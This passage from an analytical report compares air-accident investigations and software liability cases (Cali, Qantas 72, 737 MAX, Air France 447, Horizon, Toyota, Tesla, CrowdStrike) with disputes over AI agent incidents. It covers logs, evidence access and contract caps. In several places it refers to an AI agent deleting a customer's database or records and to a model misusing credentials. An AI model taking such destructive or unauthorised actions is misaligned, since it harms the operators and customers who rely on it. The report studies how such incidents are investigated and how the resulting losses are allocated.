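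The deleted phrase is broader than Amazon's denial, because a change can be AI-assisted even if a person wrote all the code. The edit might have corrected a mistake or hidden an embarrassing finding. An investigator should therefore ask for earlier drafts of an incident report and the reasons for any changes. Quinn also notes that Amazon published two rebuttals in three weeks when newspapers blamed AI, and Quinn could not recall AWS ever publishing one about a routine outage. If companies contest some causes harder than others, the public record will be more detailed about those causes, but not necessarily more accurate.

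Settlements also remove information. *Whose Risks Count?* found seven cases in which a company stopped disclosing a type of risk after an incident, and four of these followed settled lawsuits. Meta's October 2021 filing, for example, described lawsuits over its use of personal data and a settlement about facial recognition, but the passage was gone by February 2022. A settlement also usually ends a case before a court has made findings or published the evidence. Outsiders may therefore never read about the disputes in which the parties exchanged their logs.

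## Air accidents in which software and crew were both blamed

After a serious air accident, a government body takes control of the evidence and directs its examination, with help from the airline and manufacturers. Airliners have relied on software for decades, so investigators and courts have already dealt with disputes in which an airline blamed the computers while the companies that made them blamed the pilots. The parties mostly agreed on the sequence of events but argued about what had caused it and who was responsible.

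### How investigators handle an air accident

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating air accidents. Its *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2001) requires the country where an accident happens to investigate it or delegate the work to another country. The investigator-in-charge has unrestricted control over the wreckage and all other relevant material, including the flight recorders.

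A large airliner carries two recorders in crash-resistant cases. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls, and the cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' speech and other cockpit sounds. Regulators set the minimum that each must record, so the companies involved cannot leave out data that might embarrass them.

The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative to the investigation, with advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. These teams can examine the wreckage, attend tests and recorder read-outs, receive all the documents and join the discussions about causes. In return, they must hand over all the relevant information they have and may not disclose findings without permission. The airline's and manufacturer's experts therefore work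 from the same data, whereas PocketOS, Anysphere and Railway each held records that the others could not see.

Participants may still disagree about the conclusions. The investigating country sends them a draft report and allows 60 days for comments. It must then either change the report to reflect a country's comments or, if that country prefers, attach the comments to the report.

The sole purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and the rules explicitly exclude apportioning blame or liability. ICAO defines causes as actions, omissions, events, conditions, or any combination of these, that led to the accident. A report can therefore list both a pilot's mistake and a design weakness as causes without deciding which company should pay.

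The rules also restrict the use of witness statements, cockpit recordings and medical information outside the investigation. A court or other authority can release them only if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to the current investigation and future ones. Witnesses who expect their statements to be used against them may stop talking to investigators.

Many countries do not fully follow these rules. *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020) gives worldwide implementation rates of about 42% for keeping safety and judicial investigations separate while ensuring they cooperate, and about 49% for laws that protect cockpit recordings. Some countries have also stopped investigations or transferred them to other bodies, so the report came late or never. In March 2026 ICAO adopted guidance on conflicts of interest and clarified that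 investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence without delay. Those changes apply from 23 November 2028.

### What US courts may use

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and publishes its conclusions, including a "probable cause", in a report. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code bars both sides in a damages suit from using any part of that report. The ban does not cover investigators' separate factual reports on the evidence they collected, and the NTSB's *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014) confirms that courts may admit these.

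NTSB employees may testify about facts they gathered, but only in depositions or written answers, and they may not give expert opinions. These limits are meant to keep the Board from influencing lawsuits too much. Both sides can therefore start from the same facts, but each must hire its own experts to argue about causation. The line between fact and opinion is not always clear, and under the NTSB's rules a factual report may contain conclusions that its employees cannot testify about.

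Companies have reason to contest the Board's probable cause, even though it is inadmissible in court, because it affects their reputation and what regulators do next. Any company whose staff or products were involved in the accident may propose findings and a probable cause to the Board.

Cockpit recordings have extra protection. A judge may order disclosure of unpublished material only after reviewing it privately and deciding that a party needs it for a fair trial. The court must then restrict its use to the case.

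### Cali: a jury divides the fault

On 20 December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 flying from Miami hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people on board.

The crew had accepted a more direct approach to the airport and was short of time. The approach chart showed a radio beacon called Rozo, identified by the letter R. When a pilot typed R into the flight management computer, which can steer the aircraft to a chosen point, the first beacon it listed was Romeo, near Bogotá, more than 100 miles away. The pilot selected it without checking, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. The crew noticed and turned back, but the aircraft was still descending and struck a ridge.

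The two beacons had the same identifier, R, and the database allowed only one to be listed under it. Its designers had assigned R to the beacon near the larger city and stored the other under its full name, ROZO. A pilot who entered the R shown on the chart therefore could not find the Rozo beacon. Jeppesen Sanderson supplied the database, and Honeywell made the computer.

Colombian investigators blamed the crew for poor planning, for continuing despite signs that they were lost, and for not going back to basic radio navigation. They also listed as contributing factors that the computer's names differed from those on the charts and that it removed intermediate points from the display when a pilot chose a direct route. News stories about the later trial often mentioned only the findings against the crew.

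Victims' families sued American Airlines. In September 1997 a federal judge ruled that the crew had caused the crash, that no reasonable jury could find otherwise, and that the families' suits could proceed against American alone. An appeals court rejected that ruling and left blame for a jury to decide. By then American and its insurers had paid about $300 million, mostly in settlements, and wanted the two suppliers to share the cost through what lawyers call a claim for contribution.

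At the trial in Miami in 2000, American accepted that its pilots' mistakes were the main cause but argued that "a defective database" had contributed, according to Flight International. It also accused the suppliers of knowing about the defect for years without correcting or announcing it. The suppliers replied that a pilot could have retrieved the right beacon and that the crew had made the error.

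After nine weeks, the jury found that the product was defective and divided the fault, as CBS News' *Jury* reported:

| Company | Role | Share of fault | Same share of $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Airlines | Operator | 75% | $225 million |
| Jeppesen | Supplier of the database | 17% | $51 million |
| Honeywell | Maker of the computer | 8% | $24 million |

The figures in the last column are only calculations, because the court left the actual amounts to later hearings. Aviation Week's *Jury Finds Jeppesen, Honeywell Partially At Fault In Cali Crash* reported that American said it agreed with the verdict.

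The parties hardly needed to argue about how the computer behaved, because typing R in the same place with the same database always gave the same list. The jury had to decide whether the design was reasonable and how much the crew should have checked. The jury found the product defective even though a more careful pilot could have used it safely. An operator could similarly argue that an AI agent with a confusing permission setting is defective, although a jury might still assign most of the fault to the operator.

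The jury's percentages do not measure causation. If the crash required all three contributions, each would have a Shapley share of one third. The jury gave no reasons for its figures, so nobody can tell how Jeppesen's 17% divides between the design and the alleged failure to warn.

### Qantas 72: findings without reproduction

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped, throwing people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. A second, weaker drop followed a few minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members were injured.

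The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the drop to one of the aircraft's three air data units, which measure speed, altitude and the angle at which the wings meet the air. The unit had begun to send brief false values. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to false values for the angle by pushing the nose down.

The computers had a filter that should have stopped this:

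1. They compared the angles from all three units.
2. If one angle suddenly differed from the others, they ignored the new readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the difference lasted longer than a second, they stopped using that unit.
4. Otherwise, they went back to the current readings after the 1.2 seconds.

The filter worked against a single spike or a lasting fault. But if one short spike ended and another was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers accepted the second as genuine. Investigators could establish this weakness from the filter's design and the flight data without making the faulty unit fail again.

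They also worked out that the unit had probably attached the label for one measurement to the value of another. The false angles were about 50 degrees, which is impossible in normal flight but is about what a computer gets if it reads the digital code for an altitude of 37,000 feet as an angle.

The trigger for the fault remains unknown. The unit worked normally in tests after the accident. Investigators considered software errors, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and found each an unlikely trigger. They judged interference from a naval radio station near the flight path, which had been suspected, to be extremely unlikely. They did not have enough evidence to confirm or rule out that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

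Investigators found only three known cases of the fault in more than 128 million hours of operation by units of that type, so no practical test programme could be expected to reproduce it. Two of the three cases involved the same physical unit, which suggests that something in its hardware made it unusually susceptible.

The findings differ in strength. The recorder data are direct evidence of the spikes, the filter's design explains why one got through, and the pattern of false values supports the finding of a labelling error. Only the trigger is unexplained, and Airbus could make the aircraft safer without knowing it. In November 2009 investigators still could not explain the false data, but Airbus was already changing the flight control software (CAPA, 2009).

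An investigator of an AI incident can separate the questions in the same way. Even if an expert cannot make the model repeat a destructive command, they may be able to prove from the trace that it issued the command once, and from the scaffold's code that nothing would have stopped it. That evidence would support a finding against the integrator but leave open whether the model was defective.

The Australian investigators had help from their French and US counterparts, as they announced in ATSB's *Preliminary Factual Report, In-flight upset, Qantas Airbus A330* (2008). They also depended on the manufacturers' knowledge of their own equipment. They were still independent because they controlled the investigation and could check the manufacturers' work.

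### Boeing 737 MAX: two investigators, two probable causes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a sensor gave a false angle-of-attack reading, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manuals before the first crash.

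In their 2019 report, Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. Several concerned Boeing, including its assumptions about how pilots would react, its reliance on one sensor and the information missing from its pilot manuals. Others concerned a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor, incomplete maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. The report did not divide responsibility among the parties.

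The previous day's flight had provided something close to a swap experiment, with the same aircraft and fault but a different crew. That crew, which had an extra pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. This suggests that the crew's response could decide whether the aircraft survived, though it is a single comparison and the extra pilot may have made the difference. MCAS was still a cause, because without its commands neither crew would have faced that emergency.

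Investigators disagreed openly about the Ethiopian crash. By then Boeing and the US regulator had told airlines how pilots should respond, so the crew's actions mattered more. In their final report of December 2022, Ethiopian investigators named the repeated commands from MCAS as the most probable cause and described the resulting dive as unrecoverable. The NTSB, which took part because the aircraft was designed and built in the US, agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause. But it wanted to add that the crew had used too little electric trim, which could have countered MCAS, and had left the engine thrust too high. It believed a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. French investigators, who had extracted the data from the flight recorders, also thought the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew in the report.

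The Ethiopian investigators and the NTSB also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopians attributed the failure to electrical problems dating from the aircraft's production. The NTSB found that the evidence did not support this and thought an object, probably a bird, had hit the sensor.

Both sides had the recorder data, which showed when each command came and what the pilots did, but not what a competent crew could reasonably have done amid several alarms. Each also had a connection to a company involved, since Ethiopia owns the airline and the NTSB represented the country where Boeing built the aircraft. These connections are a reason to check their arguments carefully, but they do not show that either side was wrong.

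The procedure for recording dissent also worked badly. The NTSB complained that the Ethiopian report linked to an outdated version of the agency's comments instead of attaching the current one, so the agency published the current version itself.

Some of the strongest evidence about Boeing came from outside the accident investigations. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS, which a flight recorder could not have shown. Later that year Boeing accepted liability for compensation in most of the Ethiopian cases, so those families did not have to prove how the fault should be divided. Awards have continued, including $49.5 million that a federal jury granted in May 2026 to the family of a 24-year-old passenger (Yamat, 2026).

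### Air France 447: the same crash in criminal court

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected. The crew then raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift.

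Searchers recovered Air France Flight 447's recorders in 2011, two years after the crash. The evidence was still incomplete because the data recorder had not stored the speed shown to the right-hand pilot, who was flying. AI logs that omit the model's inputs leave the same gap.

French accident investigators focused mainly on the crew's actions. The criminal case against Airbus and Air France took much longer, and its outcome changed several times. Investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, appeal judges sent it to trial in May 2021, and the trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The trial court found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026).

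On 21 May 2026 the Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. In its summary, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), it identified six failures:

| Company | Failure | What the court believed would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | The cockpit display did not explain the origin of the fault | A general message in the first seconds, so that the crew could react correctly |
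| Airbus | It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident | The procedure, since experts thought the aircraft still recoverable at 35,000 feet |
| Airbus | It rated the probe failure "major" and not "hazardous" | The higher rating, which could have led the regulator to act or ground the aircraft |
| Airbus | It was slow to inform airlines about the danger | Earlier warnings and better training |
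| Air France | Its training was missing or unsuitable | Training for blocked probes at high altitude |
| Air France | It made too little use of its crews' reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009 | Passing the lessons on to its pilots |

The court found that each failure had contributed indirectly but with certainty to the situation that made the deaths possible. It rejected the defence argument that the pilots' errors were the only cause and had broken the chain of causation. Claims Journal reports that the court held the companies "solely culpable". The summary's account is narrower, because in it the court rejects the claim that the pilots alone caused the crash but does not deny that they made mistakes.

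The trial court and the Court of Appeal both had the recorder data and the accident report. They disagreed about causation, specifically whether better warnings and training would have changed what the crew did. Nobody could test that by putting the same pilots back in the same situation. Prosecutors recommended acquittal at the first trial but sought convictions on appeal.

The convictions may not be final, because Air France and Airbus both said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews questions of law. Airbus pointed out in its statement *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. A lawyer for the families said another full retrial was possible if the court found fault with the judgment, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009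 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

Four of the six failures were failures to warn people about a known danger or to prepare them for it. A developer could face a similar accusation if it learns from one customer that its model misuses credentials and does not tell the others. The evidence would be in the developer's support tickets, risk ratings and internal messages, not in any trace of the incident itself.

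### What carries over to AI systems

Aviation investigators depend on conditions that AI agents mostly lack:

| Condition in aviation | How it helps investigators | Usual situation with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators approve each software version before it flies | They know which version was running and can examine it later | Suppliers can change the model, system prompt or scaffold at any time |
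| Every large airliner carries standard recorders | They get comparable data that no single company selected | Each supplier decides what to log and for how long |
| A few manufacturers and a limited number of airlines use the same equipment | They can find similar cases and know the total hours of operation | Very many operators use different combinations of components and rarely report failures |
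| A state body controls the evidence | They can stop a company from altering or withholding it | The companies under suspicion hold most of the records |

The Qantas investigation probably depended most on the software being fixed. The filter followed the same rules on every flight, so experts could say exactly which pattern of spikes would defeat it. Nobody can yet read a language model's rules in this way, and its output may vary even when nothing has changed. The ordinary software around the model is more like the filter. A scaffold's approval step or a cloud provider's delete function follows written code, so an investigator who obtains the right version can analyse it in much the same way.

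The limited number of operators also helped investigators. They could count three failures in 128 million hours because airlines keep maintenance records and the manufacturer knew where its units were. An AI developer may know how many requests its model has answered, but not how many involved a live database or how many customers suffered losses they did not report.

Some of the procedure could work without these conditions. Companies could agree by contract to give a neutral expert all their records, let each other's specialists attend the tests, and attach any disagreement to the final report. They could also agree that a court may see the report's factual part but not the expert's opinion on the cause. But no company can impose such terms on its opponents after an incident, which is one reason for proposals to create a public investigation body for AI.

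AI investigators have one advantage over the French courts, which could only estimate how the crew of Flight 447 would have reacted to a clearer message. An expert with the full trace and the same model version can add a clearer warning and re-run the agent many times to see how it responds.

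## Software failures in court and the contracts behind them

No public body takes charge of the evidence in a private lawsuit, so each side has to get the other's records through disclosure (called discovery in the US), when a court makes the parties hand over relevant documents. Three well-known cases about faulty software depended heavily on material held by the software's maker. Many business disputes never reach disclosure, partly because a contract has already limited what anyone could win.

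### Error records in the Horizon case

The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system, in its branches across the UK in 2000. Fujitsu ran the system, and sub-postmasters, who operate local branches under contract, used it. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall in a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible, and prosecuted hundreds of them. In *Bates v Post Office*, a group of sub-postmasters argued that the software had caused the shortfalls. The Post Office replied that Horizon was "robust" and that carelessness, mistakes or crime in the branches had caused them.

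High Court judge Fraser (2019) found in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* that Horizon had caused shortfalls on numerous occasions. The most useful evidence was Fujitsu's incident tickets, called PEAKs, and its log of known errors, which engineers had written for one another years before the lawsuit. In February 2006 one engineer wrote that a problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fujitsu, through the Post Office, had played down the importance of these records at an earlier hearing, and it handed over about 5,000 known-error entries only after the trial had ended.

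The closure codes on the tickets were much less reliable than the text. Fujitsu's staff sometimes ruled out user error in a ticket and then closed it under a misleading code, so Fraser rejected a Fujitsu witness's summary of the codes. An expert who counts an AI company's support tickets by category could make the same mistake. Even so, the Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts.

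The parties also disputed whether anyone outside a branch could change its records. Fraser found that Fujitsu could, that it had tried to keep this from the court until shortly before the trial, and that it may not have told the Post Office everything. The Post Office had therefore made misleading public statements. The truth emerged through the evidence of Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee. Fujitsu had also kept poor logs of how its staff used their most powerful access rights, though it seems to have corrected this in about 2017. Without adequate logs, neither a sub-postmaster nor Fujitsu could prove whether someone at Fujitsu had altered an account.

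One bug led to a dispute between suppliers. In Horizon's early days a user could log in to two terminals at once, which could cause a mismatch between a branch's receipts and payments. Fujitsu traced the fault to Riposte, a component supplied by Escher, and wrote in July 2001 that it was "clearly a bug in the Supplier's code". Escher denied it. Fujitsu had opened the ticket in July 1999 and closed it in February 2002 as an "Administrative Response", long after the sub-postmaster had left. Fraser thought it didn't matter whose code was at fault, because he had to decide only whether Horizon as a whole had bugs. An operator suing over an AI product may likewise need to prove only that the product failed, leaving the integrator and developer to argue about the model.

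Figures from before and after a software fix gave weaker support. Branches that sold lottery tickets had to copy sales from the lottery operator's terminals into Horizon, and the Post Office issued corrections when the two disagreed. The corrections totalled £22.8 million in 2007 and less than £1 million in 2012, when a change called the Ping fix automated the transfer. Fraser concluded that the fix had remedied a deficiency in Horizon, and the Post Office's own description of the project supports him. But the total had already dropped to £4.5 million in 2011, so the fix cannot explain most of the fall.

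Fraser found that for any unexplained shortfall between 2000 and 2017, there was a material risk that Horizon was the cause, but he did not decide what had caused any individual sub-postmaster's loss. In one case, the Post Office argued that a sub-postmaster had waited nine months to report a discrepancy from January 2012. This was wrong, because the ticket recorded calls that same month, but Fraser still had too little evidence to find that a bug had caused the discrepancy. He also warned against applying his findings to the version of Horizon introduced in 2017, which was much more reliable.

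### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. In criminal cases, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to set the opposite rule. According to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a party relying on computer evidence had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, and that it had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the output. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section, and the presumption replaced it in 2000.

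The presumption is rebuttable. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains that once a defendant shows that the software may not have been working, the prosecution must prove that it was. Mason's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold for raising this doubt as low in principle. In practice, a defendant may be unable to meet it because the evidence of faults is in the supplier's records.

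It is unclear how much the presumption contributed to the Horizon convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known sub-postmaster's case in which anyone had quoted the presumption. Some respondents to a government consultation instead blamed the prosecution's failure to disclose evidence. That seems the more direct explanation, since the tickets that persuaded Fraser would have helped earlier defendants under either rule.

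The government opened that consultation in January 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69, and in March she proposed a narrower amendment that would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. In Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), the minister, Baroness Levitt, estimated that prosecutors rely on computer evidence in 90% of criminal cases. She feared that defence lawyers would demand proof of reliability in all of them, including from foreign social media companies that British authorities cannot compel to provide it. Earlier in the debate Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function. He took these examples from a letter Levitt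 had sent him that day.

Hansard records that Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after Levitt promised that the government would instead ask the committee that writes criminal court rules to require better disclosure and other safeguards where computer evidence could decide an issue. The committee discussed a narrower point about computer evidence and hearsay in May, according to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026). But its next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which mostly took effect on 5 October, did not change the parts on expert evidence and hearsay.

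Disputes between AI companies and their customers are usually civil cases, and Mason describes the presumption as a rule for courts in general, not only for criminal trials. A company could therefore rely on its own log without first proving it reliable, but would have to prove this if the other side gave a good reason to doubt it.

### Source code in *Bookout v. Toyota*

In September 2007, Jean Bookout's 2005 Toyota Camry sped out of control as she left an Oklahoma highway. She was badly hurt and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota blamed driver error, while the plaintiffs blamed the software that controlled the throttle.

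The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, examined Toyota's source code under strict security. He testified that memory corruption could stop a task that controlled the throttle, leaving the throttle open, and that the software's safeguards would not reliably detect this. Tests in which engineers deliberately stopped the task supported his account. But Barr could not show that the memory in Bookout's car had been corrupted, because restarting the computer erases that kind of fault. He argued instead that the fault was possible, that the software lacked protection against it, and that physical evidence such as skid marks suggested Bookout had been braking.

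In October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable, awarded $3 million in compensation and decided that the company had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled confidentially before the jury could consider punitive damages, which punish a defendant and come on top of compensation.

In a 2011 study for the US road safety regulator, NASA found no electronic fault that could explain reports of dangerous acceleration in Toyota cars, which seems to conflict with the verdict. NASA also said that failing to find proof did not mean such a fault was impossible. It was looking for a demonstrated cause of many reported incidents, while the jury had to decide only whether a defect was more likely than not to have caused one crash. Barr also had information that NASA lacked. He testified that NASA had believed the computer's main memory had a form of error protection that was missing from the 2005 Camry.

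Both findings can therefore be reasonable, but the verdict does not prove that the fault Barr described occurred. A jury can reach the required probability by rejecting the other explanations, even if the fault left no trace. Barr's approach, like the analysis of the Qantas aircraft's filter, would suit an agent's scaffold better than its model. A claim against the developer would therefore depend much more on repeated runs.

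### Crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

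Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a package of video and sensor data to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it could not find this data. A forensic expert working for the plaintiffs then recovered evidence of it from the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla located the data on its own servers. Tesla denied deliberately hiding it. The data helped the plaintiffs' experts reconstruct what the car had detected before the impact, and Tesla's earlier failure to produce it damaged the company's credibility at the trial.

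In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and 67% on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Total compensation was $129 million, and Tesla owed only its share:

| | Tesla's part of the award |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

Punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of what Tesla had to pay, so the 33% figure is a poor guide to the cost of the verdict. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Tesla reportedly refused to settle for $60 million before the trial.

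The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had offered no new arguments, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the case was pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, reduce punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's own share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

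An operator whose AI agent runs on a supplier's servers is in a weaker position than the Benavides family, whose expert could take the computer out of the wrecked car and examine it. The operator has no hardware to search, so it has to rely on its own copies of the data or on the supplier's cooperation.

### How a contract can override the evidence

Bookout, Benavides and Angulo had no contract with the manufacturer that set a limit on damages. An operator usually has one with its integrator, and the integrator with its developer. These terms matter most:

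- **Warranty:** a promise about the product, for example that it will work as its documentation describes.
- **Acceptance test:** an agreed test that the product must pass before the customer has to accept it and pay.
- **Exclusion:** a term that removes a whole type of loss, often lost profits.
- **Liability cap:** the most that one party can owe the other, whatever the loss.
- **Indemnity:** a promise to cover the other party's losses from certain claims, usually claims by outsiders.

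Many contracts remove the cap on liability for fraud, deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence, which is carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. The exact meaning of gross negligence depends on the contract and the law that governs it.

A conventional program that passes a fixed acceptance test should pass it again, but an AI agent may not, so the contract should set a maximum failure rate and a number of test runs. An agent that completes 300 runs without a failure could still fail in nearly 1% of real tasks, and the customer may have given up its right to complain.

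In *CIS General Insurance v IBM*, two courts differed by tens of millions of pounds over damages because they read an exclusion clause differently. They did not disagree about how the project had failed. In 2015 IBM agreed to build and run a new computer system for the insurer. The project fell behind, and in 2017 IBM ended the contract over an unpaid invoice of about £2.9 million. The trial judge found in 2021 that IBM had no right to do so. The insurer had wasted about £122 million on the project, but she held that the contract's exclusion of lost "profit, revenue, savings" also covered that money. In 2022 the Court of Appeal disagreed because the clause did not mention wasted spending. This allowed the insurer to recover the money up to the contract's cap of about £80.6 million.

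The cause of the CrowdStrike outage was also largely established before the lawsuit. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company explained that its software had expected 20 input values and the update had made it look for a 21st. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, put its losses at more than $500 million and sued in Georgia. CrowdStrike replied that Delta's systems and decisions had slowed the airline's recovery, and that the contract limited CrowdStrike's liability to a few million dollars.

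Delta is trying to avoid that limit by proving gross negligence. It argues that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. In May 2025 a judge allowed this claim to proceed, along with a computer trespass claim based on Delta's allegation that it had turned off automatic updates. She decided only that the allegations, if true, would support both claims. CrowdStrike's test and release records will therefore be the most important evidence, because they can show how careless the company was, while the crash data only show what went wrong.

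### What AI companies' standard terms promise

The standard business terms that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 both made the customer responsible for checking whether an output was suitable for its purpose and for deciding whether a person should review it. With some exceptions, they limited liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Both companies offered an indemnity against certain copyright and other intellectual property claims, but it would not cover a customer's losses if an agent deleted a database.

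Anysphere's terms for Cursor likewise make users responsible for checking its output, so an operator can face similar disclaimers from both the developer and the integrator. The integrator promises little about the model because it has received few assurances from the developer.

The developers' terms on customers' data dealt mainly with keeping it confidential and eventually deleting it. Customers could save their own inputs and outputs, but the standard terms gave them no right to the developer's internal records. Only those records could show which server had handled a request during Anthropic's 2025 infrastructure faults. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a company the size of PocketOS probably cannot.

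Public buyers have more bargaining power. The EU's model clauses for AI procurement, which a group of public buyers updated in March 2025, give the buyer technical documentation, a system that records events, and a right to audit the supplier. The clauses are voluntary and leave liability to the rest of the contract, so they give the buyer better evidence but don't change who pays. In the US, the White House budget office told federal agencies in an April 2025 memorandum to require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features to products the agencies already use.

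Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act requires supplier agreements for high-risk systems to help the provider comply with the Act. An integrator could use the access these agreements provide to investigate an incident, but the article does not give the operator any rights against the developer. It also sets no rules on how long the parties must keep evidence or who may see it in a lawsuit.

### An invented loss larger than the cap

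Suppose an operator pays an integrator $300,000 a year for an agent, and the integrator pays a developer $100,000 a year for the model it runs on. Each contract caps liability at one year's fees. The agent deletes the operator's records, causing an uninsured loss of $5 million. The table compares three outcomes.

| What the parties prove or agreed | Operator bears | Integrator bears | Developer bears |
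|---|---|---|---|
| The model was at fault, and both caps apply | $4.7 million | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| The same, but the operator had negotiated a $3 million cap with the integrator | $2 million | $2.9 million | $100,000 |
| The integrator alone was grossly negligent, and its contract lifts the cap | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

In the first row, the operator recovers $300,000 from the integrator, which then recovers $100,000 from the developer. The operator bears 94% of the loss even though everyone agrees that the fault lay in the model. Even these recoveries assume that the fault breached a promise in each contract. If the developer had promised only to supply the model "as is", the integrator might recover nothing from it.

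The second row shows why integrators resist higher caps. This integrator accepted a $3 million risk from its customer but could pass on only $100,000 of it, so it bears more than half of a loss it did not cause.

Liability caps also affect how much evidence anyone will pay for. If an expert needs $400,000 to replay the incident and test other models, it would make no financial sense for the operator to spend that on a claim worth at most $300,000. But proof of gross negligence would be worth another $4.7 million. The operator's lawyers would therefore concentrate on the integrator's test results, earlier complaints and internal warnings, and nobody might ever find the technical cause of the deletion.

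These limits apply between the companies that agreed to them. If the deletion of the records also harmed the operator's customers, those customers could generally sue companies they had no contract with, under liability rules that such caps do not control.

### Clauses that would preserve the evidence

A customer that can't get a higher cap may still be able to negotiate better access to evidence, which costs a careful supplier much less. Five clauses would have helped in disputes like those described so far:

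| Clause | What it should require | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Log access | After an incident, each company keeps the full trace of the named run and hands over a copy within a few days | Nobody has published the trace of the PocketOS deletion |
| Version retention | The supplier keeps the model, system prompt and scaffold in working order for an agreed period, or allows supervised access to them | A provider may withdraw or replace a model before an expert can test it |
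| Notice of changes | The supplier announces changes to any of these, and to how it serves the model, before they take effect | A customer cannot tell whether an update came before a rise in failures |
| Joint testing | Both sides' specialists agree on the tests, attend them and first check that an unchanged replay matches the trace | Each side can otherwise run its own tests and publish only the helpful ones |
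| Neutral expert | The contract names an expert, or someone who will appoint one, and lists the questions the expert will answer | Experts hired by opposing sides may disagree about the same data |

The log clause should also specify who pays for access. The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu set charges for audit data requests, and the parties in *Bates* disputed whether these charges had discouraged the Post Office from making them. A fee that seems reasonable for an occasional request could deter an operator from investigating small losses, which may be early signs of a larger fault.

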